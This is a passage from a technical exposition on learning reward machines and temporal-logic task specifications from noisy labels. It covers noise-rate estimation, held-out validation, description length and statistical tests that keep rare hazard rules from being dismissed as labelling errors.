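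Assuming very different values for sensitivity and specificity is riskier. If the agent assumes a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.99, one report multiplies the odds by 50, while a look with no report only halves them. If the detector falsely reports coffee in a cell on more than about 15% of looks, the agent eventually becomes nearly certain that the cell has coffee. If the detector reports an office on every look at an empty cell, more looks make the agent more confident in the mistake under either set of assumptions.

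The restarts are a problem for rare events because each one discards all stored traces, including those that record an accident. In the floor-plan experiments, the store also held at most 20 traces. If these were a random sample, an event that occurs in 0.8% of traces would appear in the store less than a fifth of the time. However, the method stores only traces that contradict its current machine, which makes surprising events more likely to appear. The agent could instead keep the old traces and relabel them with the new probabilities.

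The method also needs recognisable places that don't change. Parac and colleagues point out that tracking repeated visits is difficult in continuous spaces unless someone divides them into discrete regions. In WaterWorld, a past report of a red ball at some position barely helps predict what the agent will find there on its next visit.

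## Estimating the noise rate from the noisy traces themselves

Measuring a detector's error rates requires reference labels, which are often unavailable. The noise rate must then be estimated from the noisy traces. One method uses traces that occur more than once, and the other uses the disagreements that remain after the learner has found the best automaton it can. Both estimate how often outcome labels are wrong, and either estimate can be far off.

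### Traces that occur more than once

If two traces with identical events have different outcome labels, no automaton fits both, and at least one label is wrong. Suppose each label flips with probability η, independently of the others. The two labels disagree when exactly one of them has flipped, so the share of disagreeing pairs is

q = 2η(1 − η)

Solving for η gives

η = (1 − √(1 − 2q)) / 2

If 9.5% of pairs disagree, η is 5%. The equation has a second solution, 95%, so the user has to assume that fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

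The formula is hardly necessary for a large group of identical traces. If 20 of 400 "coffee, office" traces have the minority label, the noise rate is about 5%. The formula helps when the data contain many small groups. For example, at a noise rate of 5%, 300 sequences that each occur twice would give about 28 pairs with different labels, and estimates within one standard deviation would range from roughly 4% to 6%. Removing empty steps and immediate repeats, as Parac and colleagues do before learning, produces more matching traces.

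Several things break the estimate:

- **Missing events.** Suppose the coffee machine is empty on 10% of runs and no event records this. The trace "coffee, office" then really does fail 10% of the time. Pairs disagree 18% of the time, and the formula gives a noise rate of 10% although every label is correct. The right response is to add an event for the empty machine, and a higher tolerance would only hide the problem.
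- **A random task.** If the outcome depends partly on chance, the result is the same, but no new event can fix it.
- **Correlated errors.** A supervisor who misjudges the same kind of episode every time never contradicts himself, so the estimate is zero however many labels are wrong.

The first two raise the estimate and correlated errors lower it, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the noise rate.

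Correlated errors are common when a language model supplies the labels. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026), in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, asked GPT-4o-mini 30 times for each of a set of binary numbers whether it was divisible by three. On several numbers the model was wrong more often than right, so taking a majority vote over more answers makes the wrong result more likely. Repetition measures how inconsistent the model is, not how often it is wrong. If the model answers correctly 40% of the time on some number, pairs of answers disagree 48% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of 40% when the true rate is 60%. In the experiments of Khmelnitsky and colleagues, each sequence had one fixed answer, so repeated questions would have shown no noise.

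Comparing groups can expose some of these problems. Suppose the minority label appears on 20 of 400 "coffee, office" traces and 12 of 40 "office, coffee, office" traces. If both groups had a noise rate of 5%, the chance of 12 or more flipped labels in the second group would be below one in a million. Either the supervisor finds the second kind of episode harder to judge, or the detectors are missing an event that matters.

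A trace that occurs only once can't be compared with a repeat. The 8 accidents in the running example may have 8 different sequences, in which case the estimate would come entirely from routine episodes. If supervisors misjudge accidents more often than routine successes, the repeated traces would not show it.

### Replaying episodes to create repeats

When the data contain too few repeats, an agent can try to produce them. Corazza and colleagues built this idea into the baseline for their work on noisy rewards. It works as follows:

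1. The agent learns with its current reward machine until an episode contradicts the machine.
2. It pauses learning and replays the same trajectory until it has enough samples.
3. It replaces the different rewards for each step with an estimate of their mean.
4. It infers the smallest machine that fits the averaged rewards, using a method designed for noise-free data.

The agent has to repeat whole trajectories because it doesn't yet know which steps use the same transition in the true machine. If it knew the machine, it could pool the rewards from every episode that used a given transition.

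This was enough for Mining, but on Harvest the baseline stalled because the events record every random change in the crop's condition. A replay counts only if the crop goes through the same changes again, and the agent can't control that.

This quickly becomes impractical. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 50% chance of repeating the earlier change. A cycle of planting, watering, harvesting and selling then matches on one try in 16, so four additional samples take 64 tries on average. Two cycles match on one try in 256, so four additional samples take about 1,000 tries. Coarser events that recorded only the crop's condition at harvest, which is all the reward depends on, would match more often. But the learner would need to know in advance what the reward depends on, which is what learning the machine is meant to find out.

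Replays could also be used to estimate the bound on reward noise, which Corazza and colleagues assume is known. The gap between the highest and lowest reward in a set of replays is too small an estimate of the full range on average, because the most extreme rewards rarely turn up. If rewards are uniformly distributed, 20 replays cover about 90% of the full range on average and 5 replays cover 67%. Multiplying the observed range by 21/19 or 6/4, respectively, corrects this on average, but the result can still be too low in a particular sample, and then no machine may fit the data.

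### The smallest achievable disagreement

A different estimate uses all the traces, including those that occur once. Take any candidate automaton, and let d be the probability that its verdict on a random trace differs from the verdict of the true automaton. The candidate disagrees with the recorded label in two cases:

- The candidate is wrong and the label is right, which has probability d(1 − η).
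- The candidate is right and the label is wrong, which has probability (1 − d)η.

Adding the two gives the expected rate of disagreement:

η + (1 − 2η)d

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, derived this identity for any set of yes-or-no rules. When η is below one half, the second term is never negative, so every candidate has an expected disagreement of at least η. The true automaton has d = 0, so its expected disagreement is exactly η. The lowest disagreement over all candidates is therefore an estimate of the noise rate.

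With three verdicts and wrong labels split equally between the other two, the expected disagreement becomes η + (1 − 1.5η)d. In the Coffee example, d is 0.8% for the automaton without the hazard arrow. At a noise rate of 5%, its expected disagreement is 5.74%, or about 57 traces in 1,000.

The set of candidates has to include the true automaton. Suppose the learner considers only automata that ignore coffee, and in 20% of the traces the agent reaches the office without it. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the best candidate disagrees with about 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 23% of them. The user would conclude that almost a quarter of the labels are wrong, when most of the disagreement arises because the candidates are too small to describe the task.

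### Angluin and Laird's procedure for an unknown rate

Angluin and Laird needed an upper bound on the noise rate to work out how many examples a learner requires. The requirement grows without limit as the rate approaches one half, because labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. Their procedure finds such a bound when the user knows only that the rate is below one half:

1. Guess that the noise rate is at most 1/4.
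2. Draw a new batch of examples and measure how often each candidate rule disagrees with them. Take the lowest of these rates.
3. If the lowest rate is below the guess by a sufficient margin, stop and return the guess. The margin is 1/8 in the first round and halves in every later round.
4. Otherwise move the guess halfway to 1/2, so that it becomes 3/8, then 7/16 and so on, and return to step 2 with a larger batch.

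The batch size in round r is 2^(2r+3) × ln(N × 2^(r+2) / δ), where N is the number of candidate rules and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For Coffee, take all automata with two working states and two final ones. With three kinds of event there are 8 possible sets of events per step, which gives 4^16, or about 4.3 billion, candidates. With δ at 5%, the first rounds look like this:

| Round | Guess for the bound | Stop if the lowest disagreement is below | Traces in the batch |
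|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 873 |
| 2 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 3,578 |
| 3 | 43.75% | 40.6% | 14,665 |

Angluin and Laird prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure stops with a bound that is at least the true rate and below one half. The procedure takes at most two rounds when the true rate is 5%, but it can take five when the rate is 45%. The fifth batch needs about 246,000 traces.

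The bound this procedure returns would make a poor error tolerance. If the true noise rate is 5%, the procedure normally stops in the first round and returns 25%. A learner that could ignore 250 of the 1,000 Coffee traces would fail to learn far more than just the hazard rule. Angluin and Laird use the bound only to choose the sample size, and their learner then returns the rule with the fewest disagreements. The lowest disagreement rate in step 2 is a better estimate of the noise rate, but in the first round the batch size guarantees only that it is within 12.5 percentage points of the true rate. The same kind of guarantee to within one point would take about 130,000 traces in the worst case, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

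Step 2 also takes a lot of computation, since it compares billions of automata with every trace. Angluin and Laird prove that finding a rule with at most a given number of disagreements is NP-complete even for very simple rules, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

The proof also assumes that every label flips with the same probability. In Angluin and Laird's counterexample, the only possible examples, a and b, are both truly positive. Example a makes up 10% of the data and has a wrong label 60% of the time. Example b makes up 90% and has a wrong label 48% of the time. The correct rule, which accepts both, disagrees with 49.2% of labels, but the rule that accepts only b disagrees with 47.2%. Choosing the rule with the least disagreement therefore gives the wrong rule and underestimates the noise rate, even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

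Accidents in Coffee could follow this pattern. If supervisors recorded 5 of the 8 hazard accidents as unfinished, the correct automaton would disagree with 5 of these labels, while the automaton without the hazard arrow would disagree with only 3.

If errors can take any form, the limits are much tighter. Angluin and Laird consider an adversary who replaces a share η of the examples with whatever does the most damage. A learner can then distinguish the correct rule from one that is wrong on a share ε of cases only if η is below ε/(1 + ε). Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that this limit is exact. For a hazard rule that affects 0.8% of traces, the noise rate would have to be below 0.8%.

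### Why the estimate depends on the size limit

The lowest disagreement falls as the learner considers larger automata, at first because the additional states capture the task and later because they reproduce wrong labels. With no limit on size, an automaton can fit every trace except where identical traces have different labels. If 20 of the 50 wrong labels in the Coffee data are on copies of "coffee, office" and the other 30 are on sequences that occur once, the estimate can fall from 5% to 2%.

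In real data, the lowest misclassification rate can fall as formulas grow even when there are no labelling errors. In the robot-pushing experiment of Gaglione and colleagues, it fell by almost four percentage points between formulas of size 2 and size 3. Nobody had flipped a label, so neither rate measures label noise.

The penalty calculation from earlier shows how close the two explanations can be. When the noise rate is unknown, the natural choice for an automaton that disagrees with D of N traces is η = D/N. The cost of the labels in nats is then

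D × ln(N/D) + (N − D) × ln(N/(N − D))

This is 198.5 nats for the correct automaton with 50 disagreements, and 221.4 nats without the hazard arrow. The arrow's 22.9-nat reduction exceeds its 3.9-nat penalty, so the learner keeps the arrow without being given the noise rate.

Suppose all 50 wrong labels are on sequences that occur once, and adding one arrow per label accounts for them all. The 50 arrows add a penalty of 195.6 nats and leave no disagreements. By this measure, a noise-free task with 50 exceptions is slightly more probable than the true explanation. If each exception needs two arrows, the penalty is 391 nats and the true explanation is far more probable. The wrong verdict that forced a fifth state into the Coffee automaton needed at least two arrows, which is reassuring, but the outcome depends on the penalty per arrow, which the data don't determine.

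More traces don't determine the noise rate if their sequences never repeat, because the number of transitions needed to fit the wrong labels grows with the number of wrong labels. Repeated sequences help because no automaton can fit two different labels for the same sequence. A user can first estimate the noise rate from the repeats, then stop enlarging the automaton when its disagreement with the traces reaches that rate. This assumes that labels on rare sequences are wrong as often as labels on common ones. A user can also limit the automaton's size by testing it on held-out traces.

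### When the error rate depends on the true verdict

Supervisors may overlook an accident much more often than they invent one. Research on label noise describes such errors with a noise-transition matrix, a table that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true one. An invented example for Coffee:

| True verdict | Recorded as success | Recorded as failure | Recorded as unfinished |
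|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Failure | 5% | 40% | 55% |
| Unfinished | 1% | 1% | 98% |

If 60% of episodes are successes, 38% are unfinished and 2% are failures, the overall error rate is 3.8%, even though 60% of failures have the wrong label.

Using the matrix can reverse a decision about a rare rule. Suppose supervisors recorded 3 of the 8 accidents as failures and 5 as unfinished. A learner with a single noise rate of 3.8% counts three traces for the hazard arrow and five against it, so it drops the arrow. With the matrix, each recorded failure is 40 times more probable if the episode really failed than if it was unfinished, which adds 3.7 nats in favour of the arrow. Each accident recorded as unfinished subtracts only 0.6 nats, because supervisors often miss failures. The total is 8.2 nats in favour, which exceeds the 3.9-nat penalty for including the arrow.

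Without reference labels, one can estimate the matrix from traces whose true verdict is clear from their events. Angluin and Laird do something similar for rules made up of conditions that must all hold. Any example that violates a correct condition is truly negative, so the share of such examples with a positive label equals the noise rate. Their algorithm computes this share for every short condition that enough examples violate and takes the lowest share. It also compares the result with the overall share of negative labels, in case no correct condition has enough violations. This is much faster than comparing complete rules.

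In Coffee, an episode without an office event can't be a success. If 6 of 300 traces with no office event are labelled successes, about 2% of non-successes have a false success label. Missed office detections would inflate this estimate, which also covers only one direction of error. One direction is enough for Angluin and Laird, who assume the same rate in both, but estimating a noise matrix with separate rates requires traces that are certainly successes as well as traces that are certainly failures.

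Several annotators can supply the rest. With two possible verdicts and two annotators, there are five unknowns: the share of true successes and two error rates for each annotator. The annotators' answers can combine in four ways, and the shares of these combinations add up to 1, so they give only three independent numbers. With three annotators there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers, so three is the minimum if nothing else is known. A common method first treats the majority vote as the truth, estimates each annotator's error rates from it, recalculates the probability of each verdict, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The annotators' errors have to be independent. If a cupboard hides the broken decoration from all three, the method treats their agreement as evidence that nothing broke.

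Annotators have an advantage over repeated traces for rare events, because three people can judge an accident that happened only once.

### What automaton learners use in 2026

As of October 2026, no published automaton learner appears to estimate a noise-transition matrix or combine several annotators' labels. Corazza and colleagues mention work by Wang, Liu and Li on rewards that flip according to a fixed distribution, but don't consider it readily applicable when the reward depends on history. The closest methods use one error rate for all labels.

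*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025), a paper on a software library for learning automata, sketches a method that takes the noise rate as given. The learner starts with a large automaton and merges states. For each possible merge, it counts the observations that differ from the most common one and computes the probability of at least that many mismatches at the assumed rate. If the probability is too low, it rejects the merge. The assumed rate can decide whether a merge is rejected. With 12 mismatches in 100 observations, the probability is 0.4% at an error rate of 5% and 30% at a rate of 10%.

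Chen and colleagues' method, CAPAL, estimates the noise rate η from a small number of queries to a language model that judges whether sequences belong to the target language. To decide whether two prefixes lead to the same state, it adds the same endings to both and compares the model's answers. If the state is the same, the correct answers match, and the model's answers differ at a rate of 2η(1 − η), as for repeated traces. CAPAL treats the states as different only if the disagreement rate exceeds this level by a margin that allows for chance, and it deliberately errs towards a high estimate of η.

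This margin can hide rare differences between states. At a noise rate of 5% and a significance level of 5%, the margin for 100 endings is up to 13.6 percentage points. If two states differ on 0.8% of endings, their expected disagreement is 0.65 points above the noise level, and the margin shrinks to that size at about 44,000 endings. CAPAL can still find the difference if it has the perfect checker its convergence proof assumes, which returns a counterexample whenever the automaton is wrong. A learner with a fixed set of noisy traces has no such checker.

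*CEDAR* (2026) applies CAPAL to robot-like agents. Instead of using a perfect checker, it tests the automaton by having the agent follow a shortest path through it to success. Learning ends when the agent succeeds without producing a counterexample within its budget. The automaton can therefore miss an exception that lies off this path, such as a hazard the agent never meets, even if the noise estimate is exact.

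## Choosing the tolerance with held-out traces

A user who doesn't trust any estimate of the noise rate can choose the tolerance by running the learner at several values on part of the data and checking each resulting automaton on held-out traces. A spurious state added to explain one wrong training label rarely helps on new traces, so it usually worsens the held-out score.

### Learning at several tolerances

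1. Divide the episodes at random, for example 80% for training and 20% held out.
2. Choose tolerances from zero to well above any plausible noise rate, and learn an automaton from the training traces at each one.
3. Count how often each automaton's verdict differs from the recorded label on the held-out traces. No tolerance applies here.
4. Order the automata by size and find the point where a larger one no longer lowers the held-out disagreement.
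5. Learn again from all the traces, with the tolerance that gave that automaton.

A tolerance stated as a count has to grow in proportion to the number of traces in the last step, so K = 40 on 800 traces becomes K = 50 on 1,000. The split should also keep all versions of an episode on the same side. PROB-IRM draws ten versions of every episode, and if some went into the training set and others into the held-out set, an automaton that had memorised an unusual episode would be tested on near copies of it.

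The second step can take little compute. The algorithm of Gaglione and colleagues tries formula sizes in increasing order, so a single run with κ at zero also produces a formula for every higher κ, and the user can score them all. But ILASP needs a new search for each penalty budget.

The table shows four automata for a version of the Coffee task with 1,000 training traces, 5% wrong labels and 8 genuine hazards after the coffee. We assume that the agent reaches the office without coffee in 20% of traces, and that the largest automaton has 60 spurious arrows, which fit 30 of the 50 wrong labels and make it wrong on 3% of new traces.

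| Automaton | Arrows | Disagreement in training | Expected held-out disagreement | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores coffee | 2 | 23.5% | 23.5% | 1,030 bits |
| Lacks the hazard rule after coffee | 4 | 5.8% | 5.7% | 400 bits |
| Correct | 5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 360 bits |
| Correct plus spurious arrows | 65 | 2.0% | 7.8% | 520 bits |

Training disagreement keeps falling as the automaton grows, while held-out disagreement falls and then rises. The lowest expected held-out disagreement is 5%, because 5% of the held-out labels are wrong and even the correct automaton disagrees with them. Any automaton that differs from the correct one on some share of traces has a higher expected disagreement, by the identity from the previous section. A user who requires zero held-out disagreement will therefore reject every automaton, including the correct one.

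The lowest held-out disagreement is also an estimate of the noise rate, and it doesn't fall towards zero when the learner considers larger automata. It can still be too high if the detectors miss an event that affects the outcome. Picking the best of many automata also biases it slightly downwards. Measuring the chosen automaton's disagreement on a third set of traces, used only once at the end, corrects this bias.

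Held-out traces protect only against errors that don't repeat. If the supervisor wrongly records a failure every time the agent walks through the office, fetches coffee and returns, the same error appears in both the training and held-out traces. The automaton with a spurious state for that route then gets the best held-out score.

### Clean labels in the held-out set

*Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces* (2016) points out that held-out testing is routine in most of machine learning but not in automata learning. A Moore machine is an automaton that gives an output in every state, much as a task automaton gives a verdict. Automata learners are usually judged by exact recovery, meaning that a learner should return a machine equivalent to the true one once the training traces contain enough information to identify it. That standard doesn't help in choosing how many traces to leave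 unexplained when some are wrong.

*DeepDFA* (Umili and Capobianco, 2024) is one of the learners that do use separate data. It trains a neural network that behaves like an automaton with uncertain transitions. During training, a temperature setting gradually makes the transitions definite, until the network is an ordinary deterministic automaton. The method has no error tolerance, and its one special setting is the maximum number of states, which limits how many errors the automaton can memorise. Umili and Capobianco found that even with a generous maximum, the automaton was usually close to the true size after they merged equivalent states.

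For most of their target automata, they trained on strings of up to 30 symbols, used strings of 60 for development (when one normally chooses settings) and tested on strings of 90. To study noise, they flipped 1% of the labels in a copy of each training set, and they describe no flips in the development or test sets. With clean held-out labels, the correct automaton makes no errors, so any errors come from the learned automaton and not from the labels.

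In a real task, somebody would have to check the held-out labels by hand, which is often feasible for a few hundred traces and makes the comparison much clearer. Longer held-out traces are a good test of whether an automaton generalises, but errors from event detectors add up with length, so the lowest achievable disagreement on 60-step traces is higher than the share of wrong verdicts among 30-step traces.

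### Description length

The learner can't train on held-out traces, so with 20% held out, on average only 6.4 of the 8 accidents remain for training. The minimum description length principle avoids the split by scoring each automaton on all the data. *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* defines the best model under this principle as the one that needs the fewest bits in total to encode the model and the data with the model's help.

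When a sender and a receiver both have the events of the labelled traces, the sender can convey the labels by transmitting an automaton and a list of corrections. The list identifies the traces the automaton gets wrong and says which of the other two verdicts is right for each. A tiny automaton needs many corrections, whereas one that fits every error needs none but takes many bits to transmit.

The last column of the table adds these two parts, using the earlier figure of log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, per arrow. There are about 2²⁸² ways to choose 50 traces out of 1,000, so specifying which 50 are wrong takes 282 bits, and giving the right verdict for each takes another 50. The five arrows of the correct automaton add 28 bits, for a total of about 360. The spurious arrows shorten the corrections by 174 bits but take 339 bits to transmit.

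The result depends on how many bits the user assigns to each arrow. If each of the 30 wrong labels needed only one spurious arrow instead of two, the larger automaton would score slightly better than the correct one. Held-out testing doesn't require a penalty for size, so it is a useful check when the two parts nearly balance.

The score has to include both parts. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* applies the principle to automata learned from positive examples only, where the second part identifies the observed strings among all those the automaton accepts. It lists several well-known algorithms that shrink an automaton step by step, including evidence-driven state merging, and notes that none explicitly estimates the second part. Without that estimate, an algorithm cannot measure when further shrinking lengthens the second part by more than it shortens the first.

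ILASP's score has the same two parts, rule length and penalties. In PROB-IRM, however, the penalties always add up to the same total, so each trace counts for less as the number of traces grows. In a description length, each unexplained trace adds roughly the same number of bits however many traces there are.

The two scores can be compared by how many unexplained episodes it takes to justify one arrow. If the noise rate is 5%, the three verdicts share PROB-IRM's budget of 3,200 equally and an arrow has length 4, the scores agree when there are about 290 episodes with the verdict in question. With 2,900 such episodes, PROB-IRM gives each unexplained one a tenth of the weight that description length would. The 5% is a rate of wrong labels, and PROB-IRM assumes the labels are correct, so the comparison shows only how the weights change with the amount of data.

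### How PROB-IRM got its settings

Parac and colleagues chose their settings by random search on the Coffee task and kept them for every other task. The search drew the penalty budget from 100 to 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, so values below 1,000 were as likely as values above it. The same search also varied about a dozen settings of the neural network and its training. It did not vary several limits on the learner, including the ten-state maximum and the cut-off for small penalties.

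Coffee is a weak test of a budget. Its automaton is small, ILASP took less than 0.01% of the running time at every noise level, and in one set of runs a single search was enough to find a good machine. A budget that works there may be too low for a longer task, as the CoffeeMail results at 100 and 200 showed. An untrained agent also fails more often than it succeeds in Coffee, so hazards are common at first and the task barely tests whether a budget preserves rare events.

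ILASP's 60-minute limit also influenced the default budget of 3,200, which was the smallest at which the solver finished reliably. This is puzzling because ILASP raises a score threshold step by step until it finds a solution, and larger penalties tend to raise the best score, so one would expect a time limit to rule out high budgets. With a faster solver or a longer limit, the default might have been different even with the same noise.

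Parac and colleagues also tested β, the average error above which PROB-IRM searches for a new machine. At β = 0, it searches after every round of training. At β = 2, it searches only when the current machine gives the true verdict a probability below about 13.5%. The default of 0.6 raises that threshold to about 55%.

On CoffeeMail, where the agent relearns several times, performance hardly depended on β. Parac and colleagues attribute this to the check that keeps the old machine unless the new one scores better. With this check, a low threshold mostly wastes computing time, because needless searches seldom change the machine. Requiring a minimum number of episodes between searches limits that waste.

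This result is of little help in setting the budget, because β controls how often the learner reconsiders its machine, while the budget determines which machine it then selects. If the budget is too low to allow a hazard arrow, the check rejects the correct machine every time, even with β at zero. The check also scores both machines on the examples ILASP has just learned from, not on held-out traces, so it can't detect a machine that fits errors in those examples.

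### How the temporal-logic studies chose κ

Gaglione and colleagues flipped at most 5% of the labels and tried κ values of 0.1%, 5% and 10%. Neither they nor Raha and colleagues picked κ with held-out traces, although their benchmarks would have made this easy. Every sample came from a known formula, so they could have used the formula to label any number of new traces without error. Raha and colleagues already had a generator that turned each formula into an automaton and drew positive and negative traces from it. Scoring the learned formulas on new traces would have shown which κ gave the formula closest to the original.

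More recent work has added a tolerance without a way to set it. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for wrong events as well as wrong labels. The alternatives to an observed trace are all the traces that differ from it by at most k added or deleted events. A formula explains the observed trace if it classifies at least one of these alternatives correctly, and κ is the largest share of traces it may fail to explain. The method assumes k is known and takes κ as an input.

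The number of alternative traces grows quickly with k. A trace of 15 steps with three kinds of event has 46 alternatives at k = 1 and 1,036 at k = 2. Allowing changes can also make the learner miss a safety rule. The wastebin robot, for example, must go from the office to the trash container without entering the wet area. In one trace it visits the office, crosses the wet area and reaches the container, and the label is correctly negative. Deleting the office event is a single change, and a formula without the wet-area rule correctly rejects the altered trace. With k = 1, that formula explains every such trace in which the robot was at the office for only one step, so even κ = 0 doesn't force the learner to include the rule.

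Held-out traces would reveal the missing safety rule only if the user scored them exactly as recorded. If the user applied the same tolerance k in the test, the formula without the safety rule would again appear to make no mistakes.

### Why a good average can hide a missing rule

Dropping the hazard rule in Coffee raises the expected held-out disagreement from 5.0% to about 5.7%. On 1,000 held-out traces, the standard error of a 5% rate is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The increase is therefore about one standard error, and the correct automaton could easily score 5.7% by chance.

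How much this matters depends on how the user compares the automata. If each one gets its own random set of 1,000 traces, the automaton without the rule has the lower score about 23% of the time. If both get the same traces, the wrong labels count against both and their scores differ only on the hazard traces, so the correct automaton nearly always has the lower score.

But users often don't pick the lowest score. A common rule is to take the simplest model whose error is within one standard error of the best, and looking for the point where the curve flattens has a similar effect. Both methods sensibly guard against spurious states, but here they also remove the hazard rule. The automaton without the hazard rule falls within one standard error of the correct one about 45% of the time with 1,000 held-out traces, and about 87% of the time with 200.

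A small held-out set may also contain no accidents. If the user holds out 200 of the 1,000 traces at random, there is a 17% chance that none of the 8 accidents is among them. The two automata then tie exactly, and the user takes the smaller one. Cross-validation divides the data into parts and holds out each part in turn, so every accident counts once. The average over all parts still changes by only 0.7 points, which is easy to miss unless the user also scores the hazard traces separately.

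Description length does better here because it adds up evidence instead of averaging it. Leaving out the hazard rule lengthens the corrections by about 41 bits and saves only 5.6 bits for the arrow. Among 100,000 traces, the 8 accidents would still add about the same number of bits, but they would change an average by less than 0.01 points. The advantage disappears if the data contain only one accident, because correcting it takes 5.2 bits, less than the arrow does.

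### Held-out traces from a trained agent

The difference shrinks further when the held-out traces come from the agent's current behaviour. Suppose the agent has learned to avoid the hazard and now steps on it after the coffee in one of every 1,000 traces. The rule looks useless on these traces because the agent almost always obeys it. Dropping the rule raises the expected disagreement by only 0.09 points, and 1,000 held-out traces have a 37% chance of containing no such accident.

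PROB-IRM generates examples from its current machine to make up for the same narrowing in training data. These examples belong only in the training set. The current machine labels them and so agrees with all of them, which means that in a held-out set they would favour it over any correction.

Traces from before the agent learned to avoid accidents are a better source. In Coffee, a held-out set from the first rounds of training contains many hazards, and the user can keep this set fixed and score every later automaton on it. Its average no longer matches what the trained agent encounters, which makes it worse for estimating the current noise rate but better for checking old rules. It still underrepresents failures that only a competent agent can reach, because an untrained agent that rarely finds the coffee will seldom step on a hazard while carrying it.

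## Protecting rare events from being discarded as noise

The 8 hazard traces on their own are very strong evidence against the automaton without the hazard rule, but learners and held-out scores pool them with hundreds of traces that have nothing to do with hazards, and the total of 58 disagreements gives no reason to doubt that automaton.

### Testing one event at a time

Suppose a hazard doesn't cause failure once the agent has the coffee. The 8 hazard traces should then be labelled "unfinished", so all 8 recorded failures are labelling errors. Each trace has at most a 5% chance of being mislabelled this way, so if the errors are independent, the probability of all 8 is at most 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

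A user can run this test on any learned automaton:

1. List the patterns to check, such as single events and short sequences of events.
2. For each pattern, count the traces that contain it (n) and how many of those have a label that disagrees with the automaton (k).
3. Compute the probability of at least k wrong labels among n traces. At a noise rate of η, this is the sum of C(n, j) × η^j × (1 − η)^(n − j) for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j traces out of n.
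4. Flag the pattern if the probability is below a cut-off.

Random flips rarely trigger the test. At a 5% noise rate, 20 of 400 "coffee, office" traces are expected to have the wrong label, and the probability of at least 20 is about one half. A sequence that occurs once has a 5% chance of a flipped label.

The cut-off must account for the number of patterns tested. The office grid has eight kinds of event, which give 8 single events, 64 ordered pairs and 512 ordered triples, or 584 patterns. Testing 1,000 meaningless patterns at a 1% cut-off could produce up to about 10 false flags. Dividing the cut-off by the number of patterns, which gives 0.00001 for 1,000 patterns, keeps the chance of any false flag below 1%. Three failures in three traces have a probability of 0.05³ = 0.000125, which is above this cut-off, while four in four have a probability of 0.05⁴ = 0.00000625, which is below it.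 A pattern therefore needs at least four occurrences to be flagged.

The table gives this minimum for other cases, assuming that every trace with the pattern disagrees with the automaton. The 16 patterns combine each of two working states with each of the eight possible sets of events in the Coffee task.

| Noise rate | 16 patterns | 1,000 patterns | 1,000,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
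| 5% | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 30% | 7 | 10 | 16 |

The 8 accidents would still pass the test for 1,000 patterns if the noise rate on hazard traces were 23%, more than four times the assumed rate. They would also pass if supervisors had recorded two of them as unfinished, but not if they had recorded three that way.

A penalty based on the true noise rate already gives these 8 traces their full weight, so the test is most useful with K, κ or PROB-IRM's budget.

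### One accident, or several with a single cause

One recorded failure has a 5% probability of being an error, and two have a 0.25% probability of both being errors. If 1,000 meaningless patterns each occur twice, on average 2.5 of them will have two wrong labels. No cut-off can separate these patterns from a real hazard that has happened twice.

With so little evidence, the user can decide whether to keep the rule by comparing the harm of the two possible mistakes. Under the assumption used earlier to calculate the penalty, each additional arrow makes an automaton 50 times less probable. One accident makes the labels 19 times more probable with the hazard arrow than without it, so the odds that the rule is real are 19 to 50, a probability of 28%. After two accidents the probability is 88%. Keeping the rule after a single accident is worthwhile if missing a real hazard does more than 2.6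 times (50/19) as much harm as making the agent avoid a harmless spot. The relative harm of the two mistakes can't be estimated from the traces, so somebody who knows the task has to choose it.

Like the penalty calculation, the test assumes that errors are independent. If all 8 records come from one habit, such as recording a failure whenever the agent passes close to a decoration, they count as one piece of evidence, so it is safer to count separate occasions, with different days, places and supervisors, than to count traces.

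False alarms also weaken the test. In an earlier calculation, a hazard detector with a specificity of 0.99 reported a false hazard after the coffee in about 83 of 1,000 successful runs. Adding the 8 real accidents gives 91 traces with a reported hazard, of which 8 are failures. At a noise rate of 5%, the probability of at least 8 wrong labels among 91 is about 9%, which is too high for the test to rule out noise. The user would have to improve the detector or check the 91 reports by hand.

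### Weights and remembered rules

PROB-IRM weights its examples so that each verdict counts equally, which can protect rare outcomes. Parac and colleagues tested this on Coffee against a version that gave every example the same weight. Learning was faster and more stable with PROB-IRM's weighting. Without it, the first machines contained only the arrows to failure, because an untrained agent breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee. The weighting therefore protected the successes, which were the rare outcome at that stage.

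Whether weights protect a hazard rule depends on the number of other failures. The table assumes 1,000 traces, a penalty budget of 100 and an arrow of length 4, and ignores rounding.

| Situation | Total penalty for the 8 accidents, equal weights per trace | Total penalty, equal weights per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The accidents are the only failures | 0.8 | 33 |
| The accidents are 8 of 300 failures | 0.8 | 0.9 |

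The weights keep the rule from being discarded in the first situation and make almost no difference in the second. They also give labeling errors more influence. Suppose that 25 successes are mislabeled as failures, so the data contain 33 recorded failures. With the default budget of 3,200, each recorded failure has a penalty of 32 instead of 3.2. A single wrong label on an unusual sequence can then justify eight arrows of length 4.

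PROB-IRM also generates examples from its previous machine. It lists every path from the start to success or failure, turns every subsequence of each path into a trace, and labels the trace with the outcome the machine gives it. The correct Coffee automaton therefore produces "coffee, hazard: failure" even if the agent no longer has accidents. Parac and colleagues tested these examples on RGBC, the four-colour task, with detectors at 80% confidence, and the agent learned substantially faster with the examples than without them. The experiment measured reward on a task with no hazards, so it doesn't show how well the method preserves a rare safety rule.

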